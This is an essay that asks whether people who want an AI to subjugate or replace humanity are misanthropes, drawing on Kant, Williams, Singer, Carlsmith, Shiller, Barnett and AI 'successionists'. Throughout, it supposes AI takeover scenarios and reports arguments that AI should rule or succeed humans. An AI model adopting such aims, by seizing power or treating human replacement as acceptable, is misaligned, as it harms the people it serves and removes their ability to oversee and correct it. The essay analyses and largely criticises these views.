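Some people who identify with an AI don't want it to succeed. For example, a researcher may imagine its point of view in order to stop it. The second premise is more plausible for someone who cares about the AI or has adopted its goal.

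But you can care about someone's interests and still want them to lose. If a man's two daughters meet in a chess final, he may wish that each could win, though he knows that one must lose. Similarly, someone who cares about the AI may be sorry that it can't have what it needs and still, on balance, want people to defeat it. The third premise follows from the first two only if the person wants the AI to succeed *on balance*, however much that harms everyone else.

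Suppose she goes further and intends to bring about the AI's success. The means-end requirement then applies to her, as it did to the AI. If she believes that the AI can succeed only by subjugating people, and that it will subjugate them only if she intends this, she must intend the subjugation too, unless she gives up the goal or one of those beliefs.

The second belief might be true for an engineer whose help the AI needs, but not for a supporter who only watches. He thinks nothing he does will affect whether the AI succeeds, so he hopes for its success but doesn't intend it. The requirement applies only to intentions, so it doesn't force him to hope for the means as well. He may hope the AI finds a gentler way that nobody has thought of.

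A human supporter can also give up the goal more easily than the paperclip machine can. She probably has friends, a family and some sense of justice, which give her reasons to abandon the goal when she finds out what the AI's success would involve.

If she carries on, she has decided that the AI's success matters more than people's freedom. That may be a terrible decision, but it doesn't follow that she hates people. A surgeon who can save a patient only by amputating his leg intends to cut it off, but she may be very fond of him, and she would use a drug instead if it worked as well. Similarly, if the AI's supporter wouldn't want it to subjugate people when it could get everything it needed another way, she wants the subjugation only as a means.

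### Four people who help the machine

To test the claim that only someone who hates or condemns humankind could want an AI to subjugate it, imagine four people who knowingly help the machine take over:

- A *judge* thinks people are vile and deserve to have a master.
- A *general* hates the idea, but believes that only the machine can prevent a nuclear war that would kill billions.
- A *doctor* thinks people will be healthier and happier under the machine's rule.
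- An *engineer* wants his salary and doesn't care what happens to anyone else.

The judge is a misanthrope by Cooper and Kidd's definition, because she morally condemns humankind. She also meets Norlock's stricter standard, because she acts on her verdict. It is less clear that she hates anyone. She might want people punished but bear them no malice, as a magistrate may send a thief to prison without wishing him further harm.

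The general wants something that is bad for people, but not because it is bad for them. Kant says the enemy of humankind is content only when things go badly for others. Unlike such an enemy, the general would be relieved if people unexpectedly flourished under the machine.

Whether she condemns humankind depends on why she expects a war. She may think nuclear weapons are too dangerous for any species to own, however decent its members. But if she thinks people are too selfish and violent ever to live in peace, she holds something very like Cooper's verdict, and her regret doesn't change that. Norlock allows for misanthropes who are full of pity, such as one who regards life on earth as a kind of hospice and tries to make everyone's stay comfortable.

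The doctor seems to be the opposite of a misanthrope, since she wants people to do well. She may have a low opinion of their ability to run their own affairs, but this isn't a moral condemnation. A parent who stops a toddler from running into the road doesn't think toddlers are wicked. Her opinion would look more like contempt if she expected the machine to leave *her* free.

Norlock describes a more difficult case, that of perfectionists who want to eliminate disability from the human species and would change people for the better "whether they consent or not". They are often cheerful about the future, but Norlock calls their outlook misanthropic because they consider people as they are to be failures. By this standard, the doctor may be a misanthrope if she wants the machine to replace ordinary human beings with an improved kind, but not if she just wants people to have fewer heart attacks.

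The engineer neither hates people nor judges them. Kant calls someone who doesn't mind how others fare as long as he does well himself "selfish", not a misanthrope. Norlock observes that indifference to strangers is at least as common among people who think well of humanity as among misanthropes, and concludes that "not being a misanthrope does not make one good". The miners may have more to fear from the engineer than from the judge, because she might relent if people behaved better, but he would have to be offered a higher salary.

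A person might adopt an AI's final goal of ruling people, and so want the AI to rule them even if this achieves nothing else. She could still love them, just as a man who wants to keep songbirds in cages may adore the birds. She would have to hate people only if her goal included their misery.

One could defend the fourth premise by looking at what people do instead of what they feel. Norlock draws on Card and another philosopher, Kate Manne, who argue that misogyny need not involve hatred of women. Card applies the word to the cruellest wrongs against women, whatever the perpetrators feel. By analogy, helping to enslave humanity would be misanthropic whatever the helper felt, and all four of the machine's helpers would be guilty. This approach lets us judge the general by what we can see she did, without having to take her word for her feelings.

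However, if "misanthrope" means someone who helps to do great harm to humankind, the fourth premise becomes true almost by definition. The argument's conclusion then adds very little, because we already knew that these people are doing something terrible, and we still don't know whether they hate or condemn anyone.

### Treachery

People who call the AI's supporter a misanthrope may mean that she is a traitor. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a situation in which this charge would make sense in *The Human Prejudice* (Williams 2008). Aliens arrive on Earth who are reasonable, extremely benevolent and moderately good-looking. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and have found that they need to run them because too much independence leads to trouble. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices, along with as many of our cultural peculiarities as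 they think necessary. Grau (2016) notes in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams also considers a starker possibility, in which the aliens conclude that the universe would be better off without us.

Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to one's species. Williams thinks we already have this loyalty and rarely need to mention it, because no other creature on Earth can argue with us about it. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

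The collaborators need not hate anyone. Some may join the aliens because they can't beat them, but Williams is more interested in those who join on principle, because they believe the aliens know best. People who help an occupying army are called collaborators, and the word usually implies treachery. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question "Which side are you on?", which Williams thinks would remain. A collaborator can answer it honestly without saying whether she likes people. Similarly, a spy who betrays her country because she thinks the other side's cause is just may still love her countrymen.

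A person can also condemn much about humankind and still be loyal to it. In the last line of his essay, which Grau quotes, Williams says there are "many things to loathe about human beings" but that their sense of ethical identity as a species is not one of them. Williams would therefore side with the resisters.

How serious the charge of disloyalty is depends on how much loyalty to one's species matters. Williams compares it to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. He thinks such loyalties can give energy and character to a person's life, but he admits that people often support them with lies and violence. Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses, objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on something like genetic structure or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks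 we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and that this shows species doesn't matter to us.

Grau replies that Williams relies on our everyday idea of a human being, not a biologist's definition. We would go on treating our silicon neighbours as human because they had always lived as humans do. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes the boundary of the group less certain. If silicon neighbours can belong, perhaps an AI that had grown up among people and shared their way of life could too. A person who took its side in a quarrel would not obviously be betraying her own kind. This reasoning does not extend to the paperclip machine, which has not shared our way of life.

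### Counting everyone equally

Williams's main opponent is Peter Singer, who thinks that favouring human beings merely because they are human is a prejudice. Critics of this preference call it *speciesism*, by analogy with racism and sexism. Singer thinks that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, such as its capacity to suffer or its awareness of itself as existing over time.

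Williams asks why those characteristics should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they are simply better, we need to know from whose point of view, since the universe has none. He also sees a difference between speciesism and racism. Racists who are challenged to justify themselves usually make up further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, but "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Williams concedes that this doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

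Even if Singer is right, a person without this prejudice wouldn't have to take the AI's side, because rejecting speciesism removes a special reason to favour humans without supplying a reason to favour anyone else. Treating interests impartially means giving equal weight to equal interests, and billions of people have a strong interest in staying free. Singer is a utilitarian who counts pleasure and suffering, so on his view a machine that felt nothing would have no interests to weigh against theirs, however many paperclips it made.

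The result could be different if the AI contained a vast number of conscious minds that would suffer horribly unless it ruled us. An impartial person might then conclude that it should rule. Giving human interests the same weight as everyone else's is neither hatred nor condemnation.

Williams thinks impartial concern could have an even more drastic result. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world. Williams says that feeling all this suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide her would destroy the planet if she could.

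In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer says he has never thought that only suffering mattered. The observer would also take in the world's pleasures, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to prefer annihilation. Grau answers that those pleasures would be little comfort to anyone who truly felt so much pain. Singer's reply seems stronger as a point about his theory, since a utilitarian can use the observer to compare totals without supposing that the comparison would be bearable. But even if Williams is right, the person who destroyed the planet would not be a misanthrope, because she would be acting from too much compassion and would wipe out every creature that can suffer, not only humans.

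Williams expects utilitarians to join the collaborators. But a person can reject speciesism without being a utilitarian. If she thinks nobody should rule over capable adults against their will, she can resist alien rulers for the same reason she would resist human ones, without any loyalty to her species.

### Being decent to a paperclip-maker

Carlsmith takes a similar approach to AIs in an essay about being "nicer than Clippy", his name for the paperclip machine. He thinks decent people give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, which doesn't require adopting their goals. If aliens don't want us to kill them, that is a reason not to kill them, even if we see no point in anything they do.

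Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A liberal society lets people do this with their own property, even if it may seem silly. Then the sect grows rich by honest means, until it is on course to control most of the resources in the future, while everyone else keeps a large and secure share. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly everything else into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he insists that this is a different kind of problem from killing people and taking their belongings, and that it doesn't justify the same use of force.

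Carlsmith applies the same standard to humans. If a man woke up in a peaceful civilization that spent all its resources on paperclips, with no suffering involved, Carlsmith thinks the man should probably leave it alone, however much he preferred fun.

Carlsmith concludes that if we share the world with AIs that matter morally, they should probably have some influence over it, even if their values are very different from ours. He says that excluding them just because they aren't human would be speciesism. Williams would presumably reply that "they aren't human" can be a perfectly good reason. They would disagree less if the AI attacked, because Carlsmith's tolerance extends only to those who respect other people's boundaries. It doesn't cover a paperclip-maker that wants to murder everyone, or people who demand the right to own suffering slaves.

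A person who follows Carlsmith can therefore take an AI's side in many ways, such as arguing that it should own property, that nobody should torture it and that it should have a say in how society works. She may do this even if she isn't sure that it is conscious, since Carlsmith doubts that our idea of consciousness is clear enough to settle who deserves respect. But she would oppose the AI if it tried to subjugate people, for the same reason that she would oppose people who tried to enslave the AI. If the AI's interests really did require subjugation, she would still give them some weight, but not enough to support it.

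### Would a misanthrope want the AI to win?

People can support the AI without being misanthropes, and some misanthropes would have reason not to support it. Kidd describes four ways of living as a misanthrope, and few of them lead naturally to supporting the AI. Kant's Fugitive wants to get away from other people, and a world under permanent guard would leave him nowhere to go. Kant's Enemy might help the AI gain power, but he would be disappointed if it fed its subjects well to keep them productive.

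Kidd adds the Activist and the Quietist. An Activist, such as Confucius, condemns humankind as it is and tries to reform it. Forced obedience would not satisfy an Activist who wanted people to become good. But Kidd includes technological enhancement among the Activist's possible methods, so some Activists might welcome an AI that promised to improve human nature.

The Quietist thinks people are too bad for anyone to reform, and tries to live inconspicuously among them. In *Why Misanthropy?* (Morgan and Kidd 2023), Kidd explains that Quietists distrust ambitious moral projects, which can backfire and tend to "supercharge our vices", such as vanity and recklessness. A Quietist would therefore have reason to distrust a plan to put a superintelligence in charge of the world, which is about as ambitious as a project can be.

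A misanthropic verdict can still give someone a reason to support a particular AI. If she condemns humankind for the way it treats animals, as Cooper does, she might be tempted to support a machine that would rule people and close the factory farms. Her support would depend on the machine's goals, so she would have no such reason to support the paperclip machine, which might turn the animals into paperclips too.

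Svoboda goes further than most misanthropes, since he thinks the world would be better if humanity disappeared. But he rejects any wish to harm people. He recommends having no children, working to prevent the worst outcomes and laughing at the rest. An AI that ruled over humans would preserve the species he hopes will die out.

His case against humankind also rests partly on its long history of war, slavery and domination, so he could hardly admire a machine for enslaving people. But he might not blame the machine. He says that if creatures like rodents overran and ruined a planet, we would regret this without condemning them, because they couldn't understand what they were doing. If the paperclip machine is no more a moral agent than those creatures, he would have to blame the people who built it and add this to his case against humankind.

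## Are people who want AI to succeed humanity misanthropes?

Some people want AI to take humanity's place. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, hoped that AI would remain a tool. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

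In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes a growing subculture of *AI successionists*, who think that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we then go extinct.

### Dying out and being ruled

Succession differs from subjugation because subjugated people go on living, whereas succession may end with no people left to control. Succession could also happen with everyone's consent.

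Some people expect AI to rule humans but don't welcome the prospect. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who could see no alternative to permanent rule by an AI once superintelligence existed. He hoped the AI would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone would die. Critics call planning for such an outcome "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows it and his fellow researcher Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control, but that nobody has a good alternative plan for a world with superintelligence. Like the general who helps a machine take over to prevent a nuclear war, the employee need not think badly of humankind.

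Others hope to merge with machines and so avoid both subjugation and replacement. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2016 that without a merger "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the word "successionism" hides how many technologists want posthumans to replace our biological species. Many of them reject AI successionism because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. A person's hope to outlive her body by uploading her mind to a computer is little evidence that she condemns humankind.

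### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec calls future machines our "mind children". In a passage quoted in the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which criticizes such views, he describes them as "ourselves in more potent form". The computer scientist Richard Sutton also compares AIs to children, whom we guide and teach but don't try to control forever. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Sutton considers succession inevitable and thinks we should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence".

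This picture combines a high opinion of AI with a feeling of kinship. People don't usually have children because they despise themselves, and many parents hope their children will surpass them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. He recommends artificial offspring for our benefit, which a misanthrope would be unlikely to do.

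However, parents don't expect their children to kill them. Sutton has imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked, "is it so bad?" He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that the human form should last forever. We can agree and still object to the killing, just as someone who knows she will die one day can object to being murdered. It would be a serious moral failing to be untroubled by such a massacre, but someone could have that failing without hating humankind or judging it negatively.

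### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a more careful argument. Its main steps are:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. When we can make later generations' lives much better without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
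4. The resources that keep humans alive could support much better lives if we used them for artificial creatures.
5. So we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller supports step 3 by comparing it with a more familiar principle. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. But our choice of policy affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people in the ruined world would not have existed if we had chosen differently, so we haven't made any of them worse off. If our choice was still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more. He thinks the same consideration gives us a reason to choose a future with artificial creatures if they would have better lives.

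Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a wellbeing of 60 each or 40 billion artificial creatures with a wellbeing of 90 each (the figures are invented). The artificial population would have six times the total wellbeing and a higher average, so Shiller's argument doesn't depend on whether we want to increase the total or the average.

He rules out forcing replacement on people or asking anyone to commit suicide. Each generation of humans could be much smaller than the last. He also doesn't want to bar anyone from having children, which makes his plan less likely to work. If people who refused to die out passed that attitude on to their children, humanity would survive unless somebody stopped them.

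Shiller considers the reply that we should improve human beings instead of replacing them. He answers that it would probably be easier to design new creatures than to repair bodies that nobody designed to be repairable, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. For those who value humans because they add to the world's diversity, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. This sounds rather like Minsky's remark about computers keeping us as pets. If the people in these communities could neither leave nor challenge the arrangement, succession would have ended with the few remaining humans subjugated.

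His argument requires only a comparison of wellbeing, not a moral condemnation of humans. He does say that we are aggressive, callous and cruel to one another. But even if everyone were kind, people would still grow old, fall ill and need farmland, so he could still argue that artificial creatures would have better lives. He also accepts that someone who is sure the conclusion is wrong has a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

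The assumption that replacement would do us little harm is open to doubt. Samuel Scheffler has argued that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would despair and lose interest in much of what they value. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. That might comfort people only if they thought of the machines as their children rather than as strangers.

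### Does it matter who inherits the future?

Matthew Barnett, who thinks selfish AIs would usually do better to trade than to fight, has also criticized a common argument for delaying advanced AI. The argument is that human extinction would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth years of delay.

Barnett replies that no civilization would follow if an asteroid wiped out all complex life, whereas AIs that killed everyone could build a civilization of their own. Its members' lives might be as valuable as ours. A utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally therefore needs a reason to expect an AI civilization to be worse than a human one. Barnett thinks people who defend delay rarely give such a reason, and that most of them rely on a preference for their own species.

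One critic objects that Barnett has to show that an AI civilization would be as valuable as ours. He answers that it could be much better or much worse, and that we have little evidence either way. But the uncertainty is not quite symmetrical, because we know that humans are conscious and we don't know that AIs would be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious, and that their civilization would be worthless if they weren't. A conscious AI civilization would then have to be worth twice as much as ours for the expected values to be equal. It might be worth that much if it could contain far more lives, or far happier ones, but someone would have to argue for this. Barnett accepts that doubts about AI consciousness could support a utilitarian case for delay.

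His argument is based on impartiality and includes no complaint about people. He thinks it would be a disaster if AIs killed everyone now alive. He also argues that delaying AI would harm people, because advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. He suggests that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has a personal reason to want faster progress.

### The torch and the flame

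Faggella has a more exalted view of AI. In the talk that Vox describes, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and create forms of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in succession himself, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

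Faggella can sound contemptuous of people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and as imagining beings as far above us as we are above rodents. But calling people stupid isn't condemning them morally, and he presumably includes himself. A biologist at the symposium came closer to contempt in Svoboda's sense. He was excited about merging humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. If he counted himself among them and didn't mind what happened to the rest, he may have thought the rest mattered less than he did.

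Nick Land is harder to classify. The philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted by Mind Matters (2026), writes that Land takes joy in the idea that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". As Lê presents him, Land is committed to an absolute, inhuman knowledge of reality, which we can help only by getting out of the way. Land sides with intelligence, whatever happens to anyone's wellbeing, whereas Barnett tries to be impartial between humans and AIs, and Shiller claims that the AIs would have better lives.

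In a passage quoted in Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Lê describes Land's philosophy as a critique of human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around us. But even if people gave up that belief, Land would presumably still want intelligence to advance beyond us.

### What would be lost

To compare views about extinction, Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of *going extinct* from the state of *being extinct*. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about the state that follows:

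- *Equivalence views:* extinction is bad only if the process is bad. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened.
- *Further-loss views:* being extinct is also bad, because of what the world would lose, such as future happiness, art and science.
- *Pro-extinctionist views:* being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold this view think it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

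People can become pro-extinctionists out of pity as well as anger. Some think human life contains too much suffering, while others want to stop us from destroying the rest of nature. Only the second reason looks like an accusation against humankind.

People can also oppose the successionists without thinking that humanity must continue. Torres, who persistently criticizes them, holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. On that view, there would be nothing bad about people dying out if they all freely chose to.

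A successionist may also sincerely say that she opposes human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that, by that definition, humanity would survive even if an AI killed every member of our species and took over, because the AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. We therefore have to ask people who say they want to save humanity whether they mean our species.

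### Preferring one's own kind

The AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery admits it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to philosophies under which she should welcome the same exchange for her species.

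She would accept very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed the change, which is roughly how our ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

Panickssery says biology has built this preference into her. One commenter replies that biology has also given him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to resist. His example shows that an inborn preference isn't necessarily good. But a desire to hurt people conflicts with most of our other values, while love of one's family is among the things many people value most on reflection. So the comparison gives Panickssery little reason to abandon her preference.

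Samuel makes a related argument in Vox, saying that value is always value *to someone* and that we are valuable to ourselves. This echoes Williams's remark that the universe has no point of view. A successionist could reply that conscious AIs would also be valuable to themselves, so the argument gives us a reason to want humanity to continue but doesn't show that AIs would matter less than we do.

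If Panickssery is right, successionists lack, or have overcome, a kind of loyalty that most people feel. That might make them cold or disloyal, but not misanthropic. A father who would exchange his children for better ones doesn't love them as a father should, but he may never have wished them harm.

### Caring about all minds

Some of the successionists' opponents don't favour humans over other minds. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page published with their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on computer chips and have values very unlike ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, but they oppose building it soon because they expect the result to be terrible for nearly everyone, human or not.

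Their two main reasons are that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that feels nothing, burns all living things for fuel, and uses the energy of many galaxies to put on elaborate puppet shows with no audience. An impartial person has no reason to welcome this future, because nobody would benefit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with no tolerance for other ways of life would prevent them from ever developing, so people who want a varied future shouldn't give it absolute power.

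This argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about what AI would be like. If we could build the creatures Shiller describes, most of the argument wouldn't apply. But Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a grotesque tragedy to wipe out the people now alive.

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two stories. In one, AIs with recognizable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, make art and remember us fondly, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, an unconscious paperclip machine kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Someone could find the first future acceptable and the second catastrophic without changing her mind about how much humans matter.

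The essay then describes a hypothetical fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on their way to kill us and take the Earth. It suggests that even Google's co-founder Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, would want us to defeat them. It also suggests that resisting them would be no more prejudiced than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. On this view, our rights to life, liberty and property matter more than how advanced the newcomers are. An AI would therefore be a more acceptable successor if it didn't want to replace us by force.

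### Does wanting a successor require a verdict against humans?

Kidd thinks that a misanthropic judgment of humanity often lies behind the wish for a posthuman world. *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, his essay for Daily Philosophy, starts from Adam Kirsch's account of two "revolts against humanity". The first, *antihumanism*, is the view that we have doomed ourselves to extinction by ruining the planet. The second, *transhumanism*, is the hope of using technology to turn people into something better.

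Antihumanism is clearly misanthropic. Kidd argues that much transhumanism is too, because transhumanists and misanthropes agree that greed, cruelty and other failings are widespread in human life. They also agree that these failings come from features that make us human, such as our bodily appetites and biased reasoning. If so, politics and education cannot remove these failings, and only a world without humans could be free of them.

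This describes someone who wants posthumans *because* they would be more virtuous well enough, but not someone who wants to live for a thousand years or have a better memory, and Kidd admits that transhumanists talk more about upgrades than about vices. Someone can also believe that some creature could be morally better than us without believing that we are bad, just as a teacher can hope that her pupils will become better people than she is without thinking herself wicked. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of books by Kirsch and Adam Becker, Ćirković (2026) also rejects the comparison between transhumanism and antihumanism as a "false symmetry".

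We can test whether someone's successionism depends on a negative judgment of humans by asking whether she would still want succession if people were as kind and honest as anyone could wish. Moravec could still see machines as our mind children, Faggella could still hope for a brighter flame, and Shiller could still point to ageing and the cost of food. Barnett makes his case without mentioning human vices. By contrast, someone who wanted AI to replace us only because we torment animals would no longer have a reason to want this if we stopped.

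But a successionist can condemn humankind even when their argument doesn't depend on it. If Shiller means his remarks about human cruelty as a judgement on humankind as a whole, he is a misanthrope in Kidd's sense, though he could give up that judgement and remain a successionist.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of these views. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They can relieve this tension by deciding that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. Although the essay is hostile to this conclusion, it lists misanthropy as only one of several ideas that can help people reach it, along with concern for digital minds, the image of AIs as children, the belief that succession is inevitable and admiration for power.

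One commenter complains that it is bad form to explain away opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The complaint is fair, since a belief can be both comforting and true. The essay does include some direct objections in an appendix. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to use force or trickery.

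### How common are these views?

The reports about successionists are mostly anecdotes, and none is a survey. Vox says that the view isn't fringe and that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. But people can attend a symposium without agreeing with its organizer, and those who accept an invitation to discuss a worthy successor are not a typical sample even of AI researchers.

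Headlines can exaggerate too. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses an essay by David Price about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". The article says that some of them are "pretty okay with" humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out, which is weaker than hoping for it.

Even public statements can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 Musk, who had defended humans against Page's charge of speciesism in 2015, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species. He may have meant that, but he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans.
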